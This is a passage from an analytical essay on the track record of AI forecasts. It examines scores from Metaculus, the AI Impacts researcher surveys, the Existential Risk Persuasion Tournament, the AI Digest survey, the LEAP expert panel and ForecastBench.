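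Counting only resolved questions can reverse the conclusion about whether forecasters expected events too early or too late. Of the seven date questions that had resolved, six had events that came earlier than forecast, so forecasters seemed to have expected them too late. Dillon suspected selection bias and looked at all 41 date questions, including the 34 still open. The community had given eleven of the 41 at least a 25% chance of resolving by then. Even at the low end of the stated ranges, it expected nearly six of those eleven to have resolved, but only four had. If anything, forecasters had expected events too early, though the sample is tiny and one of the open questions perhaps should have been resolved.

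Results on the other questions looked similar. The typical forecast implied that about 17 of the 41 developments would occur, and 11 did. This would happen by chance only 2.5% of the time if the questions were independent, but Dillon pointed out that they probably weren't, and called the evidence weak. On the numerical questions, forecasters guessed too high as often as too low, but they were far too confident. Only two of the 16 answers fell inside the range that should have contained half of them. Half of the 41 developments had deadlines within 77 days, so these results are only weak evidence about forecasts made years ahead.

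The dispute about "near-chance" accuracy began on 24 March 2023 with Grilo's *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions*. Grilo found a Brier score of 0.237 for the community prediction in Metaculus's "artificial intelligence" category, against 0.126 for all subjects, and described the AI result as close to random. Metaculus replied on 30 May with *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, which examined 152 questions from four AI categories.

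| | Dillon, July 2021 | Grilo, March 2023 | Metaculus, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 41 | 46 | 64 |
| Other questions | 16 numbers, 7 dates | None scored | 88 numbers and dates |
| Time of the forecast | A quarter of the way through | Average over the question's life | Average over the question's life |
| Brier score (yes-or-no) | 0.203 | 0.237 | 0.207 |

Dillon's total of 64 and Metaculus's 64 yes-or-no questions are a coincidence, because they are different sets.

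Grilo had reported the figure for that category correctly. Metaculus objected that it covered only "a small subset" of its AI questions, which is an exaggeration if the category had 46 of the 64. But the choice of questions did affect the score. If all 46 were among Metaculus's 64, the other 18 must have had a much better average score, about 0.13. They may have been easier, or the community may have known more about them.

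Metaculus was right that a score of 0.207 is different from guessing. Always saying 50% gives exactly 0.25, and in the example of the 100 milestones, a forecaster who knew the exact probabilities also scored 0.207. In a simulation by Metaculus, even if the community's probabilities had been exactly right, its score would have been worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The simulation assumed that the questions were independent, so the score could vary even more if their outcomes shared causes. This variation makes it harder to prove whether the community was well or badly calibrated.

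Always saying 50% is also a weak baseline. About 37% of the events in Grilo's AI category happened, and forecasting that rate every time would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the community's 0.237. But nobody could have known the rate in advance. In April, Grilo published a fairer test, *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors*, in which each forecast used only the frequency of earlier "yes" answers in the category. That method scored 0.248 on AI.

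The two sides were also partly discussing different forecasts. The near-chance claim was about the community prediction, a median that gives more weight to recent answers. Metaculus's best forecast at the time was the "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to forecasters with good records and moved the result towards 0% or 100%. Grilo reported a score of 0.168 for this forecast on the same AI category, much better than chance, and Metaculus reported 0.182 on its larger set.

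Metaculus's best evidence came from questions about numbers and dates. The community's average CRPS on these was 0.096, 44% better than the 0.172 from spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. On yes-or-no questions, the community did only 17% better than always forecasting 50%. But an even spread is often an absurd forecast, and Metaculus later described this kind of baseline as "pretty easy to beat". Its description of the 2023 analysis also mentions no correction for date questions that had resolved early, although Lehmann notes that the site's public track record now includes one.

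Neither side had much evidence about long-range forecasts. In a reply to a reader, Grilo broke down the community's scores on AI questions by how long before resolution it made the forecasts. The community scored 0.205 one month ahead (40 questions), but 0.240 six months ahead (21 questions) and 0.254 a year ahead (13 questions). The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.107 a year ahead on the same 13 questions. The gap between the two could be luck with so few questions, but the community's scores give no reason to trust its AI forecasts a year in advance.

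A June 2023 analysis for Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned a set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, examined whether the forecasts tended to be too high or too low. Of 111 questions, 69 had clear answers. The Metaculus Prediction had been too low on benchmarks and too high on computing power and the number of research papers, and these errors cancelled out in the total. About 70% of the forecasts beat one that spread probability evenly across the possible answers. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice would do so on only two rolls in three. The average log score, where higher is better, was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all of the site's questions about numbers and dates, so the AI questions were either harder or attracted less careful forecasts.

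More recent evidence is scattered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews benchmark forecasts that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023, in which the Metaculus community and Steinhardt were the best calibrated. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in AI Digest's 2025 survey was about right on benchmarks overall.

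The latest Brier score for Metaculus comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which gives 0.084 for the community on 568 yes-or-no questions about all subjects. The community's earlier score on AI questions was 0.207, but easier questions could account for the whole difference, since even a perfect forecaster would score 0.084 if every question had a 9% or 91% chance of resolving yes. Scores also depend on when forecasts are measured. In 2023, the site's score on all subjects was 0.126 averaged over each question's life, but 0.092 at resolution. Nobody seems to have published a newer Brier score for Metaculus's AI questions alone, so the best-known figures for its accuracy on AI come from before most of the progress that surprised forecasters.

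## How surveys of AI researchers have scored

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks researchers who have published at leading AI venues when AI will reach various milestones, whereas Metaculus accepts forecasts from anyone. It ran this Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, with nearly the same questions each time. AI Impacts published the 2024 results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. That same month, AI solved the kind of mathematics problem that respondents had predicted was about thirty years away.

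### The respondents, the milestones and the curve

The four surveys had 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents. For the first two, in 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts invited authors from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICML, with response rates of 21% and 17%. In 2023 it added four venues and invited about 20,000 people, of whom 15% took part.

A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted its value because the response rate was so low, and researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened it. Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. The one clear bias that Grace reports in the forecast dates makes them slightly later than a representative sample's would be, because researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the usual rate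 and expected human-level AI sooner than others did.

The 2016 list had 32 narrow milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at StarCraft, and matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. By 2023 the list had 39, according to Pillay's *Katja Grace* (2024). A milestone is "feasible" when one of the best-resourced labs could reach it in less than a year if it chose to, so respondents don't have to guess which projects companies will pursue. A separate question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

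For each milestone, some respondents give the years by which they think it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Others give the chance that it will arrive within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that rises from zero towards 100%, to each person's three points. It then averages the curves year by year, and the headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) combines 1,714 answers this way.

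The headline date can differ from the typical respondent's date. If three respondents' curves give 90%, 60% and 0% by 2050, the average is 50% and the headline date is 2050, even though two of the three expect the milestone earlier. A gamma curve must eventually approach 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks HLMI may never come.

### Levermore's score for the 2016 survey

In February 2023, 6.5 years after the survey, Levermore checked how many of the 32 narrow milestones AI had met. Because "feasible" means achievable within a year, Levermore used the forecasts of what would be feasible 5.5 years after the survey, which gave labs a year to reach each milestone publicly. The forecasts implied that AI would meet about nine milestones by February 2023, and Levermore counted ten.

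With each forecast rounded down to the last probability whose date had passed, the results add up as follows:

| Forecast at the cut-off | Milestones | Met | Sum of Brier scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives a Brier score of 0.21. The six milestones that AI met despite a 10% forecast contribute 71% of the total. Most of the six involve language or code, such as transcribing speech and answering open-ended questions. The four milestones that AI missed despite a 50% forecast were folding laundry and three kinds of video game.

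Levermore concluded that the researchers had done a fairly good job, partly because their score of 0.21 would have been worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away (0.27) or 1.5 times closer (0.29). But giving every milestone a 31% chance, the share that were actually met, would have scored the same. Nobody knew that share in 2016, but using the researchers' own average forecast of about 29% for every milestone would have done almost as well. Their views on which milestones AI would reach therefore added almost nothing to their score beyond being about right on how many.

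The researchers had some idea of the order in which the milestones would be reached. When Levermore randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. That was a single random draw, though, and the average over all possible reassignments is about 0.27.

Drawing straight lines between the researchers' answers instead of rounding gives a score of 0.22, so the rounding made little difference. Shifting the dates worsens the score less with this method, to 0.23 for later dates and 0.25 for earlier ones, but the researchers' actual dates still score slightly better than either.

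The score depends more on which milestones are judged to have been met than on rounding. The first version of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023) gave a score of 0.19, which Levermore later corrected to 0.21 without explaining why. Both versions count ten milestones as met, and the correction is consistent with reversing two verdicts, so that a milestone with a 50% forecast became unmet and one with a 10% forecast became met. The first reversal would not have changed the average, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. The second would have raised that milestone's score from 0.01 to 0.81, and the average by 0.025.

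Other verdicts are debatable, and Levermore's own 90% interval for the number of milestones met ran from 7 to 15. Levermore counted beating professional testers at all Atari games as unmet. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual benchmark, but Atari's console had hundreds of games. Three months after the release of ChatGPT, Levermore also counted writing a high-school essay that would earn high marks as unmet. Counting both milestones as met would raise the score to 0.26, slightly worse than always predicting 50%.

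### The 2016 milestones since 2023

Nobody seems to have rescored the list since. A new check would be much more informative, because 28 of the 32 median dates had passed by the summer of 2026, compared with only eight at Levermore's cut-off.

At least two milestones that Levermore counted as unmet now appear to have been met. AI reached the high-school essay milestone about on time. The researchers' median date was 2023, and GPT-4, released that March, could write such an essay by any ordinary standard. AI reached the Putnam milestone about 25 years before their median date of 2051. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best student scored 90.

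A third milestone, which the researchers expected in 2066, requires AI to both come up with and prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals. AI has reached most of it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to hundreds of open problems. Tim Santens, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". But people had already posed the problems, so a strict judge could still call the milestone unmet.

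These three aren't a fair sample. Anyone doing a proper rescoring would also have to decide whether any robot folds laundry as well as a person, which the researchers expected by about the start of 2022.

### How the dates moved between surveys

| Year by which researchers gave a 50% chance | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines able to do every occupation | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
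| Writing simple Python code | 2026 | about 2027 | 2025 |

AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gives 2059 as the 2022 survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* implies 2060. A small prediction market on the next survey's result, *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*, includes the earlier dates for occupations.

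The forecast date for automating every occupation moved most. It moved 26 years later between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 48 years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier in those fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. AI Impacts also tripled the number of venues from which it recruited researchers, so some of the change could reflect the new respondents.

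*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate survey from 2019 that asked again about 18 narrow milestones from the 2016 survey. Researchers now expected 13 of them sooner. But their median date for AI beating the best players at Angry Birds, the milestone they had expected first in 2016, moved from mid-2020 to late 2022.

The researchers were slow to notice what AI could already do in Python. Levermore counted the milestone as met in February 2023, but that October the median respondent still expected it in 2025. Some may have read the wording strictly, since the code had to be efficient and readable as well as correct. Still, a survey date in the near future may mean only that many respondents haven't tried the latest systems.

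### How the wording changes the dates

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The predicted date for machines doing every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for HLMI. It was 104 years later in the 2022 survey and 69 years later in the 2023 survey. AI Impacts assigns the two questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain a gap this large.

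The lead-up to the questions may explain some of the difference between the two answers. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents consider particular jobs, such as surgeon, and think of one they expect to be among the last to be automated. This brings difficult cases to mind, while the question about "every task" is easier to answer in the abstract. It isn't clear which answer is closer to what researchers believe.

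News reports usually quote the HLMI date. Grace acknowledged in 2022 that leaving out the occupation answers biased the headline, and AI Impacts argued for combining both sets of answers in its reanalysis of the 2023 data. A combined date would keep the earlier HLMI date from getting all the attention, but it would be a compromise between two incompatible answers.

Asking for a year also gives different results from asking for a probability. In 2016, respondents asked for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance typically gave one 40 years away. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years typically said 30%. This is probably why some writers, including Levermore, give the survey's forecast as 2056, while AI Impacts, which combines both groups, gives 2061.

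The same thing happened with some narrow milestones, including an AI-written song good enough for the top forty. Respondents gave it a 50% chance within ten years under one wording and 27.5% under the other. Levermore compared the wordings on ten milestones and found that asking for a probability led to later forecasts on five, earlier ones on two and no difference on three.

This complicates any score. The first group's Brier score on that milestone would be 0.25 whether or not an AI could produce such a song by 2026, while the second group's would be 0.53 if one could and 0.08 if none could. The two groups came from the same population and presumably knew the same things, so the difference would come from how the question was asked rather than from how well each group understood AI. Levermore scored only the answers that named years, because none of the periods in the other version had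 ended yet.

The first of those periods, ten years, ended in 2026. A new check could score the answers to each wording separately on the same milestones to see which wording gives better probabilities. For HLMI, a checker would also have to choose between the question about tasks and the one about occupations. If HLMI arrived in 2060, the 2023 respondents would have been 13 years too early on the tasks question and 56 years too late on the occupations question.

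### The 2024 survey and the Millennium problems

The latest survey's forecast for one milestone has already proved badly wrong. Todd reports that in December 2024 the median researcher expected AI to solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem 21 months after the survey. The arguments about journals and prize rules don't matter much here, because the survey defines feasibility by what a lab can do, not by when an institution recognises it.

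If the researchers thought the chance was the same every year, a median of 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026 and a Brier score of 0.92. The probability they had in mind may have been lower, because people usually expect the yearly chance of solving a hard problem to start low and rise later. In 2016, for example, their median for the Putnam was 35 years away, and they gave it only a 10% chance within 15 years.

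The survey a year earlier did no better. Its median forecast for such a problem was 27 years away, or 2050, according to VentureBeat. The next survey's median was four years later, although AI had been improving quickly. The shift may be due to chance, because AI Impacts shows some questions to as few as 5% of respondents, which would be about 80 people in 2024.

Few others predicted this milestone. Todd, who expected faster progress than most forecasters, gave AI a 7% chance of reaching it by the end of 2027. He had thought solving difficult problems with known answers might be much easier for AI than having new insights. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

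This 28-year miss doesn't mean that the survey's other dates are also 28 years too late. In 2023, the researchers expected HLMI in 2047, three years before they expected AI to solve a Millennium problem. They seem to have assumed that solving one would take roughly the abilities that would let a machine do everything else. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that sceptical computer scientists made a similar assumption twenty years ago. They expected AI to solve Millennium problems only shortly before it became powerful enough to take over the world.

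AI instead solved the problem while it still did many ordinary jobs worse than people. The researchers got both the date and the order of events wrong. They had also got both wrong in 2016, when they expected robots to fold laundry before AI could write good Python code. Correcting the HLMI date for the error in mathematics would move it to 2019, which has already passed without HLMI.

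## How forecasting tournaments and expert panels have scored

The surveys of AI researchers don't show whether people with more forecasting practice, or more time to think, would have done better. Three exercises give some evidence: a tournament in 2022, a public survey about AI progress in 2025, and an expert panel that has answered monthly questions since June 2025.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts, answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of forecasting and discussion, in which participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

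By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. Four of these concerned AI's results on well-known tests, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
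| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. If each figure is the chance a group gave to a result at least as good as the real one, a forecaster with perfect probabilities would average about 50%. On four independent questions, such a forecaster would average 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about one time in 25, and 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in a thousand. Without the olympiad question, which could be scored only because gold came early, the odds are about one in eight for the experts and one in 120 for the superforecasters. Progress on these tests is correlated, so bad luck is a more plausible explanation than these odds suggest, particularly for the experts.

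Both the superforecasters and machine learning researchers underestimated progress in the contests that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, which also included MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in the second year the researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The two exercises overlap in period and subject, so their results are not fully independent.

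Both groups instead overestimated progress on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which helped them on AI and hurt them on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations and could easily be due to chance. More AI questions would probably have put the experts ahead, and more questions about hydrogen would have favoured the superforecasters.

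Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile among the participants. But as the section on scoring described, individual participants didn't beat a forecast of "no change" or a simple extension of the trend across the 38 questions. "No change" would still have been a terrible forecast for MATH.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views about long-run dangers to trust. They sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, so people who worried about AI were about as accurate at short-run forecasting as people who didn't. Few of the 38 questions were about AI, so this is a weak test of who understands it. Even a forecaster who correctly predicted benchmark scores for 2024 could be wrong about whether humanity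 can control much more capable systems.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest recruited most of the survey's 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. Of the respondents, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. They were much more likely to expect rapid progress than the tournament's superforecasters.

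They forecast where things would stand at the end of 2025:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
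| OpenAI's cybersecurity risk rating rises to medium | Low | 60% chance | Yes |
| Its biological, chemical and nuclear rating rises to high | Medium | 30% chance | Yes |
| Its model autonomy rating rises to medium | Low | 65% chance | Yes |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

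On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1. The table leaves out the persuasion rating, which OpenAI dropped.

The median forecasts for benchmarks were good, but the near-perfect one for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards, and these errors offset each other in the overall median. The RE-Bench outcome is uncertain because it comes from one model on five of the seven tasks, and stronger models might have scored higher.

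The largest benchmark error was on Cybench. Judging by the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts, some failed to extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because these would suggest their models were dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents expected scores to climb quickly to the benchmark's practical ceiling of around 90%, but scores stopped short of it.

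The median forecasts for the three scored risk ratings have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%. This is very weak evidence, because there are only three questions, all related and all about one company's ratings of its own models. The miss on biological and chemical weapons is informative mainly because it shows that respondents doubted models would give much practical help to people with basic training. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 probably does give such help.

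The revenue forecasts were the most striking failure. The outdated starting value explains part of the error, but many respondents were also extrapolating growth of two to three times a year. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, whereas actual revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey and made the same mistake. Reviewing her answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence, she found she had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath, yet had forecast revenue of only about $17 billion. In earlier years she felt she had done the reverse, underestimating benchmarks and overestimating practical usefulness. She then forecast that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March that already seemed clearly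 too low, she wrote in the blog's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), which suggests that forecasters who correct for one year's error may overcorrect the next.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of including the outcome. On the seven numerical questions, the share of ranges that included the outcome ran from 58% for revenue to 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and averaged 77%. That average is close to the 80% expected from well-calibrated forecasters, but the roughly 900 ranges concern only seven outcomes, so one more surprise like revenue would have lowered it noticeably.

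People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, by a margin that could be chance. One reason accuracy differed so little is that the two groups disagree partly about what benchmarks mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away, but someone with that view can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they measure progress towards AGI. As in the 2022 tournament, the accuracy of short-run forecasts did little to resolve disagreements about the long run.

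### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started LEAP in June 2025 to get precise forecasts from the kind of people governments consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff at AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

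Most of the panel's questions have deadlines in 2026, 2030 or 2040, but events have already overtaken several forecasts:

| Question | Median forecast | Known so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2030 | Experts 33% | At least 33% |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
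| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Experts 60% chance | AI-generated Navier–Stokes proof published in September 2026 |

A benchmark record can only rise, so the median expert's forecast for FrontierMath is too low by at least 19 points, and the median public forecast by at least 44. Only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030.

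Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hardest level of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, which the median expert had forecast for five years later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the experts substantially underestimated progress.

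A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, covering three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. The 95% confidence interval for five out of 15 runs from 15% to 58%. Its lower end is above the 14% forecast for 2026 but well below the 33% forecast for 2030. The benchmark's problems also change over time, and the question counts the best result on any set, which gives models many chances at a lucky score. The experts should have allowed for that, but it means they probably misjudged AI's ability by less than the gap between their forecasts and the score. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would make the forecasts less accurate.

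The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR's update of 8 May, published before the survey ended, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a time horizon of three hours and six minutes. The panel had expected roughly that much progress by the end of December.

The Millennium forecast would get a respectable score despite poor timing. A 60% forecast for something that happens has a Brier score of 0.16, better than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. But if the experts thought the chance was the same every year, 60% by 2040 implies only about 7% by September 2026. Because the question has a single distant deadline, the score is the same whether the event came in the second year or the fifteenth. The panel still did better than the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey, whose median date for such a solution was about 2054. The experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving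 more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%.

### What the 23% meant

One of the panel's most quoted results, the 23% for a "rapid" scenario, is hard to compare with outcomes. Panelists forecast what share of the panel would choose that scenario over a slow or moderate one in 2030, but the institute's report first presented the figure as a probability.

Yarrow Bouchard noticed the mistake, and the blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out why it matters. The report had mixed up three questions:

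- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice?
- What share of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The panel had answered the third, a footnote described the second, and the main text gave the result as an answer to the first.

The chance someone gives to rapid progress can be far from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose someone thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Because the panel's scoring rule penalises the square of the error, their best forecast of the share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. If someone with the same view of the panel instead forecasts a share of 23%, they must think rapid progress has only about a 4% chance.

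Many panelists probably just gave their own probability of rapid progress. One superforecaster said he had done so, and the scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages with no reminder of the question at the end. The correction made the report's wording accurate, but nobody can now tell which answers were panelists' own probabilities, so the experts' beliefs can't be recovered.

The institute had good reason to ask an indirect question, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas the organisers can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the report, argued that the error did not greatly affect its five main findings. Titotal accepts that the error concerned only one of 18 questions, but replies that only a few of those questions dealt with AI progress as a whole. The institute could have asked for the direct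 probability first and then for the scorable forecast.

Bouchard also objected that the "slow" scenario was ambitious, since it included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists who doubted even that had no slower scenario to choose. This may have led them to expect more "moderate" and "rapid" votes than they would have if there had been one.

### When AI would match superforecasters

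In its fifth survey, which the institute published in February 2026, the panel predicted when AI would beat human superforecasters on ForecastBench. This benchmark, also run by the institute, compares how accurately AI systems and superforecasters assign probabilities to future events. The median prediction was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

The superforecasters expected the earliest date, reversing the usual order, but many thought the milestone would mean little. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes their reasons. Many of the questions concern weather, sports and financial data, where quick access matters more than judgement. The organisers also test several systems every two weeks, so one might eventually beat the human score by chance. These forecasters had read the question carefully and were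 predicting when a system would pass the test, rather than when it would have the ability being tested.

In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of every AI model. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, discussed this result alongside a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms, the first named system to do so.

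Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. Teams that discuss and revise their forecasts usually do better. The institute itself warns that the statistical adjustment linking the old human forecasts to new questions becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices that come with some questions, because an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

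Copying market prices would be a problem for humans on this benchmark too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with the prices they saw and found none that clearly beat those prices. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. On these questions, the test can't distinguish well between good judgement and accurate copying of the market.

Metaculus's contests avoid an outdated human baseline because professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by an average of 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap is far too small to distinguish from zero, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

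The evidence from both contests supports rough parity between AI and the superforecasters in 2026. A tie doesn't strictly settle the panel's question, which requires AI to beat them, but the experts' forecast of 2030 already looks too late and the public's forecast of 2033 much too late. Cowen was right, and people who had simply extended the trend also did well. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that they had long expected AI to pass the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. The forecaster Robert de Neufville argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he reversed that view in August 2026. He explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI's solutions to open mathematics problems had removed one of his main reasons for doubt.

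### Whether nearly everyone was too slow

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd concluded from results like these that he and nearly everyone else except company leaders had underestimated AI over the previous eighteen months. Three of the five outcomes he forecast for LEAP were within his stated ranges, but progress on the other two, FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, was much faster than he expected.

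The AI Digest respondents are an exception to "nearly everyone". Around the start of 2025, their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%. In August, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more optimistic than most of the panel. The difference may partly reflect different starting points, because AI Digest used OpenAI's own score for o3, which was higher than Epoch AI's. Even so, the respondents to this public survey, mostly junior people who expected rapid progress, had made a better forecast months earlier.

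Todd gives two main explanations for the underestimates. One is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the faster and slower trends.

This was a smaller mistake than it sounds. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete starts at one hour and doubles every eight months or every four. After 16 months it will be either four hours or 16. A forecast of eight hours will be wrong by a factor of two either way, but someone who can't tell which trend is right has no better single number to give. The error would be to give a narrow range around eight hours. Todd's misses also aren't independent, because he made one judgement about the trend and applied it to several benchmarks.

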